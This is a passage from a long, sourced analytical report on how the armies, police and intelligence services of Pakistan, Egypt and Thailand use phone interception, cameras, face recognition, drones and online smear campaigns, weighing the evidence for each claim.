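On 29 May Sattar banned surveillance without a warrant under the Investigation for Fair Trial Act of 2013, and barred phone companies from letting anyone use their equipment for such surveillance. At the next hearing, on 25 June, the companies described LIMS, and the government's reports showed that no court had ever issued a warrant under the 2013 act. He concluded that the agencies had either never needed to tap a phone in eleven years or had done it illegally. He held the prime minister and cabinet collectively responsible for any mass surveillance, began contempt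 proceedings against the heads of the PTA, and gave the government six weeks to say who had installed LIMS and who operated it.

The hearings showed that LIMS exists and how it works, but not that it produced the leaked recordings. Sattar inferred from the number of leaks that somebody was systematically recording the country's leaders. A hacked phone or a hidden microphone could explain some of the leaks, and a few from 2022 seem to be recordings of conversations inside the prime minister's office, which a phone tap wouldn't have caught.

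On 19 August 2024 two Supreme Court judges suspended both orders and stopped the case, Dawn reported, so the government never had to answer Sattar's questions. The government had argued that the High Court went beyond the petitions and that its ban was hindering work against terrorism and foreign spies. This was a serious argument, because phone companies had also stopped giving data to the police for criminal cases, although Sattar's June order had already told them to resume.

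One of the two judges, Amin-ud-Din Khan, suggested that the speakers might have leaked the recordings themselves. The other complained that "no one wants to get to the truth". A larger bench, which did not include the second judge, took over the case. That winter it gave the government more time to decide whether it still wanted a separate official inquiry into the leaks, according to Dawn. Amin-ud-Din Khan became the first chief justice of Pakistan's new Federal Constitutional Court in November 2025, and appeals over the ISI's powers would probably now go to his court.

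### What the law lets the ISI do

On 8 July 2024, less than two weeks after Sattar's second order, the technology ministry gave the ISI explicit authority to intercept calls and messages and to trace calls. The ISI may nominate any officer of grade 18 or above, roughly equivalent to a major, to do this. The ministry's notification, as Dawn quotes it, covers national security and "the apprehension of any offence", which could mean almost any crime. Amnesty International says that IB officers have the same access, but the notification names only the ISI.

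The 2013 act is much stricter. An agency must present its evidence to the interior minister and then persuade a High Court judge, and the offence must involve terrorism. The notification avoids these requirements by relying on a 1996 telecoms law that applies regardless of other laws. The 2013 act has a similar clause, so by its own terms, each law overrides the other. Courts usually prefer the later law, but Qazi notes that nobody has settled which one prevails.

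Two lawyers challenged the notification in court within four days, according to the Islamabad High Court's *Shafqat Mehmood Chauhan, etc. Vs Federation of Pakistan, etc* (2024). Others filed challenges in the High Courts in Lahore and Sindh, and the cases were still pending in mid-2025. The United Nations Human Rights Committee also criticised the notification but can't enforce its view.

The case left the ISI in a stronger legal position. During Sattar's hearings, the government denied having authorised any agency to tap phones, which made it hard to defend the practice as lawful. It can now cite the notification as authorisation. Civilian governments have tapped phones too. In 1996 the president dismissed Benazir Bhutto's government partly because it had used the IB to tap the phones of judges, party leaders and senior military officers. The Supreme Court then ruled that such tapping violated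 the constitution.

### Khan's party, journalists and activists

The clearest evidence of blocking against Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), comes from just before the election of 8 February 2024. Tests by the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which measures internet censorship, found that Pakistani networks were blocking the party's website, a site listing its candidates, and the investigative news outlet Fact Focus. According to Asia News Network, Amnesty's report treats the blocking as proof that the new firewall was working. That is likely, since the firewall was in place two months earlier, but phone companies can also block sites themselves, and a failed connection doesn't always show which equipment caused it. The authorities also slowed the internet during the party's online rallies.

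On election day the government suspended mobile phone service across the country, citing security. Bombings in Balochistan had killed more than two dozen people the day before. PTI had lost its election symbol and was backing independents, and the suspension made it harder for the party to tell its voters which candidates to vote for.

The government can shut down a network without a firewall by ordering telecom companies to suspend service. The Supreme Court made such orders easier in 2020, when it ruled that the government could suspend phone service in advance of a threat without declaring an emergency. Amnesty's report cites 77 shutdowns between 2016 and 2024, 24 of them in 2024. Some districts of Balochistan have had no mobile internet for years, and in August 2025 the authorities cut off mobile data across the whole province for weeks, saying that militants used it to coordinate attacks.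 Shutdowns in Balochistan and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa have also disrupted protests by Baloch and Pashtun groups, which accuse the army of abductions and killings. The army denies this.

Evidence of surveillance against particular people is more limited. One journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story about corruption, officials asked the people he called, "why did he call you?" This happened even with WhatsApp calls, he said, and he now goes months without speaking to his family. Officers could get ordinary call records from LIMS. To learn whom he called on WhatsApp, they would have needed to match traffic at both ends, hack a phone or find an informer, so his account doesn't show which system they used. Other journalists described hacks or attempted hacks of e-mail, WhatsApp and X accounts, according to *Authorities’ surveillance capabilities, including online*, a report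 by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

In the summer of 2025, somebody used WhatsApp to attack the phone of a human rights lawyer from Balochistan with Predator, a commercial spyware product, according to Amnesty International's *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025). Amnesty doesn't name the operator. A Pakistani agency is the obvious suspect, given the target, but the evidence of state use is weaker than it is for LIMS. Campaigners were still warning about spyware, LIMS and web monitoring in July 2026, according to Journalism Pakistan's *DRF USA report warns of expanding cyber surveillance in Pakistan*.

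### Who watches the cameras

Pakistan's Safe City camera systems belong to provincial governments and the police. Punjab set up an authority for them about ten years ago and began in Lahore, with a Chinese-built system planned to have around 8,000 cameras. Islamabad's police operate a smaller system under the interior ministry. Sindh started much later, in Karachi, where the first phase called for about 1,300 cameras and the contractor was a state company under the Ministry of Defence Production. Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and Balochistan have been slower still, although most of the militant violence happens there.

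Most of the everyday work is issuing traffic fines, handling emergency calls and tracking stolen cars. Punjab's authority advertises face recognition, but that is poor evidence of how well the technology works or how often police use it. A large share of Lahore's cameras were out of order for long periods while officials argued with the contractor about maintenance.

The army can benefit from the cameras without running them. After Khan's supporters attacked army buildings in May 2023, officials in Punjab said they were identifying suspects from camera footage, NADRA's photographs and geofencing, which means listing the phones that were near a place at a given time. Police made thousands of arrests and handed some suspects to the army. Military courts sentenced 85 civilians in December 2024, and a Supreme Court bench upheld such trials the following May. The officials didn't publish how many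 suspects each method identified. Many of the rioters had filmed themselves and posted the videos, so investigators may not have needed face matching to identify them.

### The armed forces' own AI

The air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in August 2020. It said the centre would research machine learning, analyse large amounts of data, and use both in air operations. Like other air forces, it gives the speed of modern combat as the reason. The centre's opening doesn't show that any aircraft or drone uses its software in combat.

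Pakistan's account of its May 2025 fighting with India mainly describes good data links and long-range missiles, neither of which needs machine learning, although the fighting is sometimes cited as evidence of Pakistani military AI. Pakistan's air force said it shot down several Indian jets by linking its fighters, radars and electronic warfare units, and the government later used this to justify the Defence Forces Act. India admitted losing aircraft but didn't give a number.

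Both sides also used drones on a scale new to their conflict. India's military said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May, probably to test air defences and gather intelligence. It said the first wreckage suggested they were a Turkish model. Pakistan disputed much of India's account, but later said its own armed drones had flown over Indian cities, including Delhi. Pakistan also reported shooting down dozens of Israeli-made loitering munitions sent by India. Neither government has shown that Pakistan's drones chose their own targets. Even without that ability, a large number of drones flying to preset coordinates would force an enemy to switch on its radars.

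In August 2025, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. The army tested a cruise missile with a stated range of 750 kilometres the next month, so the command has real weapons, but they are meant for a war with India and have little to do with AI or control at home. Pakistan doesn't appear to have created a similar command for drones.

### Drones at home

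Pakistan's army has used armed drones inside the country for over a decade. In September 2015 it announced that a Pakistani-made drone, the Burraq, had killed three militants in North Waziristan, near the Afghan border. It has since acquired larger Chinese and Turkish models. The army says it needs them against the Pakistani Taliban and other groups that hide in mountains where ground troops take heavy losses. These groups kill hundreds of soldiers and police in a bad year.

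Drones have also killed civilians. In March 2025, strikes near Katlang in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa killed about ten people, whose relatives said they were shepherds. The provincial government called the raid a counter-terrorism operation but acknowledged that civilians had died. In May, a suspected drone attack killed four children near Mir Ali, in North Waziristan. Residents blamed the army, which denied responsibility and blamed the Pakistani Taliban. Militants there drop bombs from small commercial drones, so it can be hard to tell who carried out an attack without wreckage or flight records.

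The army may soon buy more. On 16 September 2026 Munir received a delegation from the American defence company POWERUS, led by Robert Bret Velicovich, a former US Army intelligence specialist who has written a memoir about hunting militants with drones. They discussed "defence procurement, production and capacity building", according to *Field Marshal stresses tech innovation for national security* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Radio Pakistan. The report mentions no contract, product or price, and so far only the talks are documented. Munir now commands all three services, so he could deploy what he buys across the armed forces more easily than earlier army chiefs could.

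## What does Egypt's army control, and what belongs to the police?

Egypt's interior ministry, which commands the police, runs most of the surveillance that Egyptians encounter in daily life, including the only face recognition that officials have confirmed using. The army's role is less visible. It hosts the government's main data centre, owns most of the company building the new capital, and operates the military drones. The General Intelligence Service (GIS), which reports to the president, has its own cameras.

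| System | Who runs it | The army's part | What is known about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon data centre | Armed forces | Owner and host | Officials claim AI analysis but give no details |
| New capital's street cameras | Interior ministry, according to a retired general | 51 per cent of the city's developer | The supplier announced video analysis in 2019 |
| Security Operations Center | Interior ministry | None known | The ministry says face recognition solved one case |
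| Emergency network | Ministries have their own control centres | Its signals branch helps set them up | None documented |
| MOIEG-PASS identity app | Interior ministry | None known | Face matching to confirm a user's identity |
| Military drones | Armed forces | Owner | None documented |

### The Octagon

Sisi opened the State Strategic Command Headquarters on 4 July 2026, wearing army uniform for one of the few times in more than a decade. It stands in the New Administrative Capital, a city under construction in the desert east of Cairo, and most people call it the Octagon, after its eight octagonal buildings. Its size is unclear. The Egyptian Presidency's *Inauguration of State Strategic Command Headquarters, New Capital* (2026) gives an area of 22,000 feddans, or about 92 square kilometres. New Lines Magazine's *Egypt’s Counterrevolution Erects a Monument to Its Own Survival* gives a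 little over 9 million square metres, about a tenth of that. The Presidency's figure probably has an extra zero, since 2,200 feddans is 9.2 million square metres.

The presidency says the Octagon has data centres to store and process "national data", and fast links to the field armies, the provinces and every state institution. AI is supposed to analyse the incoming data and show the results on giant screens. The presidency doesn't say which data or software this involves, or give an example of a decision the analysis has informed. Breaking Defense's *Egypt inaugurates sprawling ‘Octagon’ military headquarters complex* (2026) quotes Gawdat Bahgat of the National Defense University in Washington, who said that the construction "by itself does not mean anything" and that its value depends on how it operates.

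There is better evidence for the data centre than for the AI. In June 2026 the prime minister visited a technical support centre in the new capital's Government District, where about 50,000 civil servants work. Its director told him that the ministries get their computing services from the state's main data centre at the Strategic Command, and that his engineers are in constant contact with the staff there (Daily News Egypt, *Egypt’s premier inspects New Capital command centre*). Civilian ministries therefore depend on computers inside a military headquarters. The army could presumably cut a ministry off from its own records, which would give it leverage over any future civilian government. The report doesn't show that officers read the ministries' files, which may be encrypted.

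At the opening, Sisi departed from his prepared text to explain the location. He recalled that crowds had besieged the Constitutional Court, the cabinet and a complex of television studios, and had threatened the defence ministry. "It was imperative for the state to move out of the capital," he said, so that this couldn't happen again. New Lines Magazine links his explanation to the 2011 uprising, which he mentioned repeatedly in the speech. But the sieges he listed came after Mubarak's fall, under the generals and then Morsi. Sisi was on the military council during the earlier ones, so he knows that crowds can also threaten officers who have just taken power.

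Timothy Kaldas of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy told the magazine that the project is "about regime security first and foremost". Retired generals interviewed in Al Majalla's *Egypt’s new military brain tucked away deep in the sand* also mention protection from sieges, along with cyberattacks and the strikes that destroyed Iran's command systems. Some critics reply that putting every headquarters in one place makes them easier for an enemy to attack. Janes, a defence publisher, used satellite images and a ministry video to locate modern air defence missiles just west of the complex, so the planners have at least considered air attack. Protecting the regime from crowds is compatible with defending against foreign attack, but most of the protection against crowds comes from the complex's remote desert location and doesn't depend on its computers.

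### An army company's city, with police cameras

The defence ministry owns 51 per cent of the Administrative Capital Urban Development Company, which manages the new capital. Sayigh (2026) explains in *Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that two military agencies split this stake and receive shares of the rent that ministries and private investors pay there. The company's general manager is a major general.

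Published counts of the city's cameras range from 6,000 to 28,000. In January 2023 Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported more than 6,000 cameras in a surveillance system developed by the American company Honeywell. According to el-Hamalawy's *Cairo’s Panopticon 2.0*, Major General Ahmad Zaki Abdin, who once ran the project, spoke of more than 28,000, all wired to a control centre run by the interior ministry. The director of the technical support centre said in 2026 that the Government District alone had 14,000. The counts probably refer to different areas and stages of construction, and the Government District figure may include cameras inside offices.

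Honeywell said in 2019 that its software could monitor crowds and traffic, detect thefts, and pick out suspicious people or objects, and that government officials could watch live video. The statement, as Context quotes it, doesn't mention face recognition or specify which officials could watch. If Abdin's account is right, the police watch streets that an army company built, and the army would have to ask the police for footage or get it through a joint body.

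Egypt Independent's *Automated traffic enforcement to arrive on Cairo’s streets soon* (2026) reports that cameras also enforce traffic rules automatically in the new capital and on the main roads to New Alamein, a new city on the Mediterranean coast, and that the system will come to Cairo. Automatic fines normally require reading number plates, so the same cameras could record where a particular car goes. Urban planners who saw the designs for the capital told el-Hamalawy that its gates and cameras would track every car and person entering or leaving. Their account is evidence of what the designers intended, but it doesn't show that the system works.

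The army has itself looked into face recognition. In 2019 the defence minister, Mohamed Zaki, inspected projects at the Armed Forces Information Systems Institute, and the ministry's video of the visit showed a face recognition system. The system reportedly came from Yitu, a Chinese company, according to *Inside the Surveillance Apparatus* (el-Hamalawy and M_Osint, 2026), a newsletter guest post by a pseudonymous researcher. The video shows only a demonstration, and officials have never confirmed that the army adopted the system. By 2021 the Arab Organization for Industrialization, a state arms conglomerate, was also advertising cameras that it described as entirely Egyptian-made.

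### The interior ministry's operations center

The interior ministry revealed its Security Operations Center in 2025 in "Hidden World", a promotional film about internet crime. Satellite images suggest that builders finished the center in late 2024. According to the film, the center connects several security services through one software platform and uses AI to analyse video from thousands of cameras across Egypt. The film also says that face recognition helped solve a criminal case connected with the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach with anonymity software. M_Osint calls this the ministry's first official acknowledgement that it uses face recognition.

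Police use of face recognition is therefore documented, but only in one case, which the ministry chose to publicize. The film doesn't give error rates, describe the watchlist, or show whether the software searched live video or a single saved picture. Investigators in a dark web case would more likely have had a saved picture.

M_Osint counted enough desks in the film to seat 76 officers on a shift, 72 of them in clusters of six. With only 7,200 cameras, each of the 72 would have 100 to watch, so the officers can't be watching most of the video live. The film doesn't show whether software picks out what they see, as the ministry claims, or whether they mostly go back to recordings after something has happened.

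### Is face recognition used against the opposition?

In January 2026 Hossam el-Hamalawy and M_Osint found "no conclusive public evidence" that Egypt had used face recognition directly for political repression. Their finding deserves some weight because el-Hamalawy, an exiled socialist activist who has written a book about Sisi's counter-revolution, has every reason to publish such a case if he knows of one. But secrecy could also explain the lack of evidence, since Egyptian prosecutors seldom have to explain how the police found a suspect.

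A more recent study suggests that the police often don't need it. The Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), an Egyptian rights group, collected 400 statements that the interior ministry posted on Facebook between April 2025 and April 2026. According to AFTE's *How does the Ministry of the Interior monitor social media users* (2026), 62.5 per cent of the cases began when officials noticed something circulating online, only 5 per cent began with an official report, and the rest came from investigations and enforcement campaigns. The ministry decides which cases to announce, so these shares reflect its publicity choices as well as its police work.

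Many of the people arrested made entertainment videos, and the ministry accused them of offending "family values" by the way they danced, spoke or looked. In a case closer to politics, police arrested Sayed Moshagheb, a member of the militant football fan group Ultras White Knights, after videos spread of people celebrating his release from prison. His lawyers said the videos had caused the arrest. People who post under their own names, or whose friends film them at a party, are easy to identify without face matching.

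It is also unclear how officials find the videos. In 2014 the ministry sought software to search social media for keywords and analyse how people interacted, and a court later refused to stop the project. AFTE says the current monitoring may use AI and that, given what commercial tools can do, the authorities probably use them or something similar. But it acknowledges that no document shows the government using the commercial programs it names. Staff could also produce many of the same cases by scrolling through popular videos.

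The state is also collecting more facial data. On 14 February 2026 the interior ministry released a trial version of MOIEG-PASS, a phone app that uses Egyptian-made face recognition to confirm who is using a government service (Ahram Online, *Egypt launches biometric verification app for government online services*, 2026). In August the telecoms regulator moved to add biometric checks for mobile phone lines. The interior ministry also helped the communications ministry build a wider platform for identity checks and electronic signatures, and the Egyptian company CyShield was among the developers, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt launches biometric verification and e-signature platform for digital services*.

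These checks don't identify people in a crowd, but if the state keeps the selfies, a later search could use them. They would be recent, clear photographs, which Myanmar's registry often lacks. Amira al-Adly, a member of parliament, asked that month who would hold the data and what it was for. She wanted a "sovereign entity" to supervise it, according to Egypt Independent's *MP raises concerns over Egyptian state collecting facial recognition data* (2026). In Egypt that phrase usually means the presidency, the army or an intelligence service, so her safeguard could give the photographs to the agencies that critics worry about.

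### Where the army and police meet

In April 2015 the government set up a national committee to coordinate street cameras. An assistant interior minister chairs it, and its members include Military Intelligence, the GIS and Homeland Security (the interior ministry's political police). According to el-Hamalawy, its task is to oversee cameras in every province and link them in a national grid that all the security services can use. The government has also made shops, workplaces and schools install cameras, many more of which could be connected to such a grid.

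El-Hamalawy describes a rough division in which the interior ministry and the GIS watch most civilian places, while Military Intelligence and the military police watch barracks and other army sites. The GIS handles universities, some school exams and public squares. The army also has cameras along the border with Gaza. The committee gives Military Intelligence a way to see the civilian places too. But the committee's mandate isn't evidence that the grid exists, and no published document shows an army officer searching police video.

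The agencies also have a history of not sharing information with each other. A 2003 telecommunications law gives the interior ministry, the armed forces, the GIS and the Administrative Control Authority (an anti-corruption agency) powers to monitor networks and users. Ramy Raoof, an Egyptian technologist who investigated the agencies' foreign purchases, told el-Hamalawy that after 2011 four agencies separately bought the same spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. Raoof said that none of them knew about the others' purchases, but the company did and tripled its price for all of them. Having several services that can spy independently may still suit a ruler who fears any one of them.

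The emergency network was meant to unify official communications. Sisi opened its main control centre in the new capital on 31 October 2022. The Egyptian Presidency's *The Unified National Network for Emergency Services and Public Safety* (2022) describes 31,300 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, a cost of a billion dollars, and plans for 27 control centres in the provinces. Much of its work is routine, such as locating emergency callers, connecting ambulances, and supplying terminals for a nuclear power plant. It also provides devices and a shared data system to police in the field.

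The presidency doesn't name a supplier in its description. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint used a promotional film to identify the control centre's video software as a Huawei product, and say that Huawei was reportedly the only company represented at the opening. They infer that the Security Operations Center probably runs on similar Huawei equipment. That is a reasonable guess, but the interior ministry may have chosen another supplier.

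The army helps install the emergency network. The social solidarity ministry, which pays welfare benefits, set up its own control centre with the Signal Department of the Armed Forces, according to the State Information Service's *Ministry of Social Solidarity inaugurates emergency network control center*. The centre began trial operation under Maya Morsi, who became minister in July 2024. Sisi had said in 2022 that the system would be complete within four months (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sisi Inaugurates Unified National Network for Emergency to Secure Data across Egypt*), so at least this part came more than a year late. As with the Octagon's data centre, army engineers run or install equipment that civilians depend on. The published descriptions don't make clear whether this lets officers see the data that passes through it.

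### What the privacy law leaves out

Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law of 2020 requires consent or another legal basis to process a person's data, but it exempts data held by national security bodies. The law counts the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the GIS and the Administrative Control Authority as such bodies. The exemption covers both the army and the police, so it would make little difference to a citizen which of them held their photograph.

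Where civilian data is stored could matter a great deal, however, because a health ministry has duties under the law and the defence ministry doesn't. If a health ministry's records are on servers in the Octagon, a lawyer could argue that the health ministry still holds them and the army only provides the machines, while the army could argue that it holds them itself. Egyptian courts have little record of deciding such disputes against the military.

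Other laws set limits, but so far the police haven't had to stop monitoring social media. AFTE says the anti-terrorism law and the cybercrime law of 2018 require an order from prosecutors or investigators before officials intercept messages or seize data, and that both assume a particular crime. It finds no law that openly allows general monitoring of social media. The ministry could argue that a public video is public and that the police have a general duty to investigate crimes. AFTE argues that people don't give up their privacy by posting a picture of a party.

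### Drones

The armed forces own Egypt's military drones, about which less is publicly known than about Myanmar's or Pakistan's. In the second half of the 2010s Egypt bought Wing Loong armed drones from China, when the United States was reluctant to sell armed drones to Arab states. It had already assembled a Chinese surveillance drone, the ASN-209, under licence. Turkey's foreign minister said in February 2024 that his country had also agreed to supply drones, a deal that ended a decade of hostility over Sisi's coup. In 2025 the Turkish state company Havelsan agreed to make small vertical take-off drones with the Arab Organization for Industrialization.

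Egypt also designs its own drones. It showed a surveillance drone called the Nut at an arms fair in 2021. The International Trade Administration's *Egypt Country Commercial Guide*, an American government handbook for exporters, lists two local companies that are developing drones and guided munitions, Robotics Engineering Systems and Amstone. Sayigh counts smaller, cheaper drones among the few improvements in an arms industry that exports almost nothing.

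There is little independent evidence of how the army uses its drones. For about a decade it fought an Islamic State affiliate in northern Sinai. It kept journalists out of the area but published videos of air strikes there. Drones are well suited to watching desert tracks, but Egypt didn't necessarily carry out every strike in Sinai. The New York Times reported in February 2018 that Israel had carried out more than 100 air strikes there with Sisi's approval, some with unmarked drones. Egypt's army denied it.

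The army has often announced the destruction of smugglers' convoys on the border with Libya, usually crediting the air force without naming the aircraft. No published source shows an Egyptian drone choosing its own target, and a crew on the ground chooses targets for the Wing Loong drone.

The army also does police work in the desert. In November 2026, its spokesman announced that troops had arrested 691 people, 540 of them foreigners, in a campaign against illegal gold mining in the Eastern Desert (Samir, 2026, *Two Military Officers Martyred as Egypt Arrests 691 in Crackdown*). Surveillance drones would help the army find mining camps, but could just as easily watch other people there. In the crowded Nile Valley, the police make most arrests and the army is seldom needed.

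### How the army pays, and for how long

Nobody outside the state can trace money from an army lease to a particular camera or server, because the military's accounts are secret and the main state auditors have no authority over them. Sayigh shows that the army earns more from controlling land than from making things, a system he calls "landlord capitalism".

The state owns about 94 per cent of Egypt's land, and civilian use of that land requires the defence ministry's approval. The ministry also charges businesses for sites along most highways. Military agencies manage public construction projects, while private contractors do the building. Government and business insiders say the agencies keep between 5 and 35 per cent of the budget as a fee. In the new capital, the army also collects part of the ministries' rent, and the state runs civil servants' computers from the army's headquarters.

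The army's hundred or so companies, which make or sell goods from cement to food, matter less for revenue. Several lose money, and the treasury covers their losses. Sayigh thinks they survive mainly because they give senior officers jobs and income, which helps keep the officers loyal to Sisi.

Development on army-controlled land depends on borrowing. State-owned banks lend to the developers, and the government repays the foreign debt. Debt service takes 64 per cent of state spending in the proposed budget for 2026–27. Egypt received about 200 billion dollars in loans, grants and politically motivated investment between 2013 and 2024. In 2024 and 2025 it received or was promised another 87 billion in investment, aid and debt relief. It is running out of large coastal sites to sell to Gulf investors, and demand for new housing was weakening by mid-2026. In 2024, 49 new cities had a total of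 only 1.7 million residents.

Economists have predicted before that Egypt's finances would collapse, and each time somebody has bailed the country out. The United Arab Emirates put 35 billion dollars into a stretch of coast in 2024, partly because Egypt's size, its border with Gaza and its control of the Suez Canal make its allies unwilling to let it fail. Sayigh accepts this, but it leaves the system dependent on decisions by Gulf governments and the International Monetary Fund. If the money stopped, installed cameras would keep working for a while, but Egypt needs dollars for imported spare parts, software licences and new drones. Sisi would have to choose between paying for these and paying for the officers' privileges, and disappointing the officers would be risky for him.

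He may be preparing for this by moving valuable assets closer to himself. Mustaqbal Misr, an air force agency founded in 2022, already supervises about half of Egypt's cultivated land. In July 2026 Sisi drafted a law to turn it into a nominally civilian authority under his direct control. The authority would be exempt from taxes and ordinary regulations, have two investment funds, and add communications and information technology to its remit. If it built data centres or networks, they would belong to neither the army nor the police, and their managers would answer only to the president.

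## How does Thailand's army use these tools without formally governing?

Thailand's army watches civilians mainly through the Internal Security Operations Command (ISOC). ISOC is legally part of the prime minister's office and an elected prime minister heads it, but army officers run it, and it operates whether or not generals are in government. Its surveillance is heaviest in the Muslim-majority provinces near Malaysia, where the state has collected people's facial data and DNA. Elsewhere, the best evidence against the army concerns online smear campaigns, which seem to rely more on staff and friendly influencers than on AI.

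### An army command in the prime minister's office

ISOC began as a body for fighting communist insurgents in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2001 and 2002, Thaksin cut its powers and the army's role in it, and the government installed by the 2006 coup strengthened both, according to the International Commission of Jurists (2010), a lawyers' human rights group. The legislature appointed after the coup then passed the law that governs ISOC, the Government Gazette's *Act on Internal Security, 2008* (2008).

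Under the Act, the prime minister is ISOC's director, the army commander is deputy director, and the army's chief of staff is the secretary who directs its daily work. The prime minister can delegate his powers to the army commander in writing. The general in charge of each army region also heads ISOC there. Provincial governors, who are civilian officials, run the provincial offices but report to the regional general on internal security, even when the cabinet is entirely civilian.

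ISOC has some of its powers at all times throughout Thailand, as the International Commission of Jurists' *Understanding the Internal Security Act* (2010) points out. It may monitor and investigate anything that could threaten internal security. Government agencies must lend it staff when its director asks, and must follow its plans once the cabinet has approved them. It must also encourage people to uphold "nation, religion, and king", a duty vague enough to cover a good deal of political work.

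ISOC needs a cabinet resolution covering a particular area and period to use stronger powers. It can then impose curfews, close roads, and order people to do or stop doing things with electronic equipment, and its officers can investigate crimes as police do. The Act does not expressly allow ISOC to tap phones, but the cabinet can transfer another agency's legal powers to it.

A prime minister could in principle use the same law to control ISOC, but ISOC's role has grown. Prachatai English reported that the junta's November 2017 amendment to the Act gave ISOC more involvement in the judicial process. The political scientist Puangthong Pawakapan, in *The Central Role of Thailand's Internal Security Operations Command*, describes ISOC as a tool with which conservative elites can control electoral democracy. ISOC reportedly received more than 100 billion baht (almost 3 billion US dollars) between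 2013 and 2023, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Thailand's Disinformation Operations*, but the total doesn't show how much paid for surveillance.

### Face scans and DNA in the south

More than 7,000 people have died since 2004 in the separatist conflict in Pattani, Yala, Narathiwat and part of Songkhla, where most people are Malay Muslims. Special security laws there give soldiers wider powers than ISOC has elsewhere. Martial law, for example, lets them search homes and hold people for up to seven days without a warrant.

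In June 2019 the government ordered mobile phone users in Thailand's Muslim south to re-register their SIM cards with a face scan. Insurgents had used phones to set off bombs, and officials wanted to know who owned each SIM card. The civilian telecoms regulator issued the order to three private phone companies, so the army didn't have to enforce it. Rina Chandran reports in *In Thailand's Muslim south, phones cut off in surveillance crackdown* that customers also had to give fingerprints, but other accounts mention only a photograph and an identity card.

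The companies texted their customers and then cut off thousands who missed the deadline in 2020. One was the elderly mother of Wannawawee Waeyoh, a teacher, who lost touch with her during the pandemic. Some people had refused to register because they distrusted the government. Many others were old or lived in villages, and lockdowns made it hard to reach a town to register. The authorities have published no count, but Pornpen Khongkachonkiet of the Cross Cultural Foundation, a Thai rights group, estimated that the companies had cut off or might cut off about a third of the region's nearly one million SIM cards.

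A police commander told Chandran that fewer phone-triggered bombs had gone off since the order, and that biometrics had made suspects easier to track. The face scans may have helped, but the order took effect just as the lockdowns began, so the fall in bombings is weak evidence of that.

The security forces have also collected DNA from Malay Muslims since 2012, for a database they use to investigate attacks. The Cross Cultural Foundation received at least 139 reports of forced collection between January and September 2019. During the annual military draft, officers took DNA from at least 20,250 men between 4 and 11 April 2019, according to Darika Bamrungchok, who cites research by the foundation's Chanatip Tatiyakaroonwong. Some people said officers had them sign a consent form only after taking the sample. Prayuth, then prime minister, said giving DNA was voluntary and that the practice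 would spread to other regions.

Matching DNA from a bomb fragment against a database is ordinary forensic work and doesn't require AI. A match can link a person to an object, but it can't show when or why they touched it.

### Do the SIM photographs feed the cameras?

In October 2020 Ahmed Shaheed, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of religion, wrote that Thai authorities "reportedly" watched Muslims with AI-enabled cameras, citing Duay Jai Group, a local rights organisation. But when reporters asked the group's director, Anchana Heemmina, whether the military used such cameras, she said she wasn't sure, though she thought the SIM registration would make it possible.

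ISOC's southern command denied all of it that November, as BenarNews reported in *Thai Military Denies Using AI to Monitor Muslims in Deep South*. Its deputy spokesman, Colonel Watcharagorn On-ngern, said the command didn't use AI-enabled cameras to monitor people in the region. He called the link with SIM registration "just a false assumption" and said the idea was impractical because there was "too much room for error".

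About a year later, an ISOC spokesperson told Chandran that biometrics and facial recognition were an essential part of its "monitoring and risk notification system" for identifying insurgents. Either the earlier denial was wrong or ISOC had started using face recognition in the meantime. The later statement documents the use of face recognition in the south, but only in general terms. The spokesperson didn't say where the system gets its photographs, so the transfer of SIM photographs to the cameras is still only a possibility.

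The camera counts are also inconclusive. Chandran reports more than 8,000 AI-enabled cameras connected to a central system. Jean Linis-Dinco, in *In Thailand, AI is a tool for surveillance and stifling dissent*, counts about 8,200 that "could be equipped with AI", a much weaker claim, even though she criticises the programme. Neither names a supplier or describes an arrest that began with a face match.

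Watcharagorn had a point about errors, since a list of hundreds of thousands of faces would produce many false matches. But investigators could use the photographs more selectively. After a bombing, they could search the SIM register for faces similar to one recorded by a nearby camera, then check the results by hand. This would be very hard for outsiders to detect, and Thailand's data protection law, which exempts state security work, wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

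The insurgents can still organise large attacks. On 22 and 23 August 2026 they carried out 75 attacks and acts of sabotage, which injured 11 people and damaged 17 buildings by ISOC's count (bangkokbiznews, 2026). They also damaged surveillance cameras, power lines and communications (Thai PBS, 2026). Prime Minister Anutin conceded that intelligence in the region had to improve. He also said that neither the military nor the politicians led the other, although he is legally ISOC's director (Thai PBS, *นายกฯ รับต้องปรับปรุงการข่าวพื้นที่ชายแดนใต้*, 2026).

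Officials in Narathiwat province responded to the attacks by promising to close illegal crossings along its 184-kilometre border with Malaysia and to use an AI system to help watch the border (Voice TV's *นราธิวาสยกระดับคุมเข้มชายแดน* (2026)). The attacks show that years of collecting faces and DNA haven't given the army reliable warning, though nobody knows how many other attacks this surveillance prevented.

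Elsewhere, cameras often belong to the police. On the tourist island of Phuket, the provincial police are building an AI camera network called Phuket Eyes, according to *Phuket Advances "Phuket Eyes" AI for Crime & Traffic* (Jeff Tomas, 2026).

### Smear campaigns against politicians and activists

In October 2020, during large protests for reform of the monarchy, Twitter removed 926 accounts that it attributed with high confidence to the Royal Thai Army. The accounts praised the army and attacked opposition politicians. Researchers at Stanford found that the accounts had few followers and that hardly anyone responded to them.

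An opposition MP later showed leaked video of an army office where staff promoted the government and attacked its opponents online, according to Thai Enquirer's *New hashtag trends on Twitter after more details emerge*. The army had dismissed the MP's earlier documents as falsified and filed a complaint against him (Bangkok Post's *MP's claim irks army*).

The largest disclosure came on 25 March 2025, when another opposition member, Chayaphon Satondee, published documents about a joint military and police "Cyber Team". He said military and police officers had leaked them. Prachatai English reported that the documents describe more than 84,000 attacks on dozens of people. They also mention attempts to get passwords by phishing or brute-force guessing, according to Amnesty International's *Thailand* (2025). The files describe Amnesty as a "high-value target" (Amnesty International's *The State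 of the World's Human Rights; Thailand 2025*).

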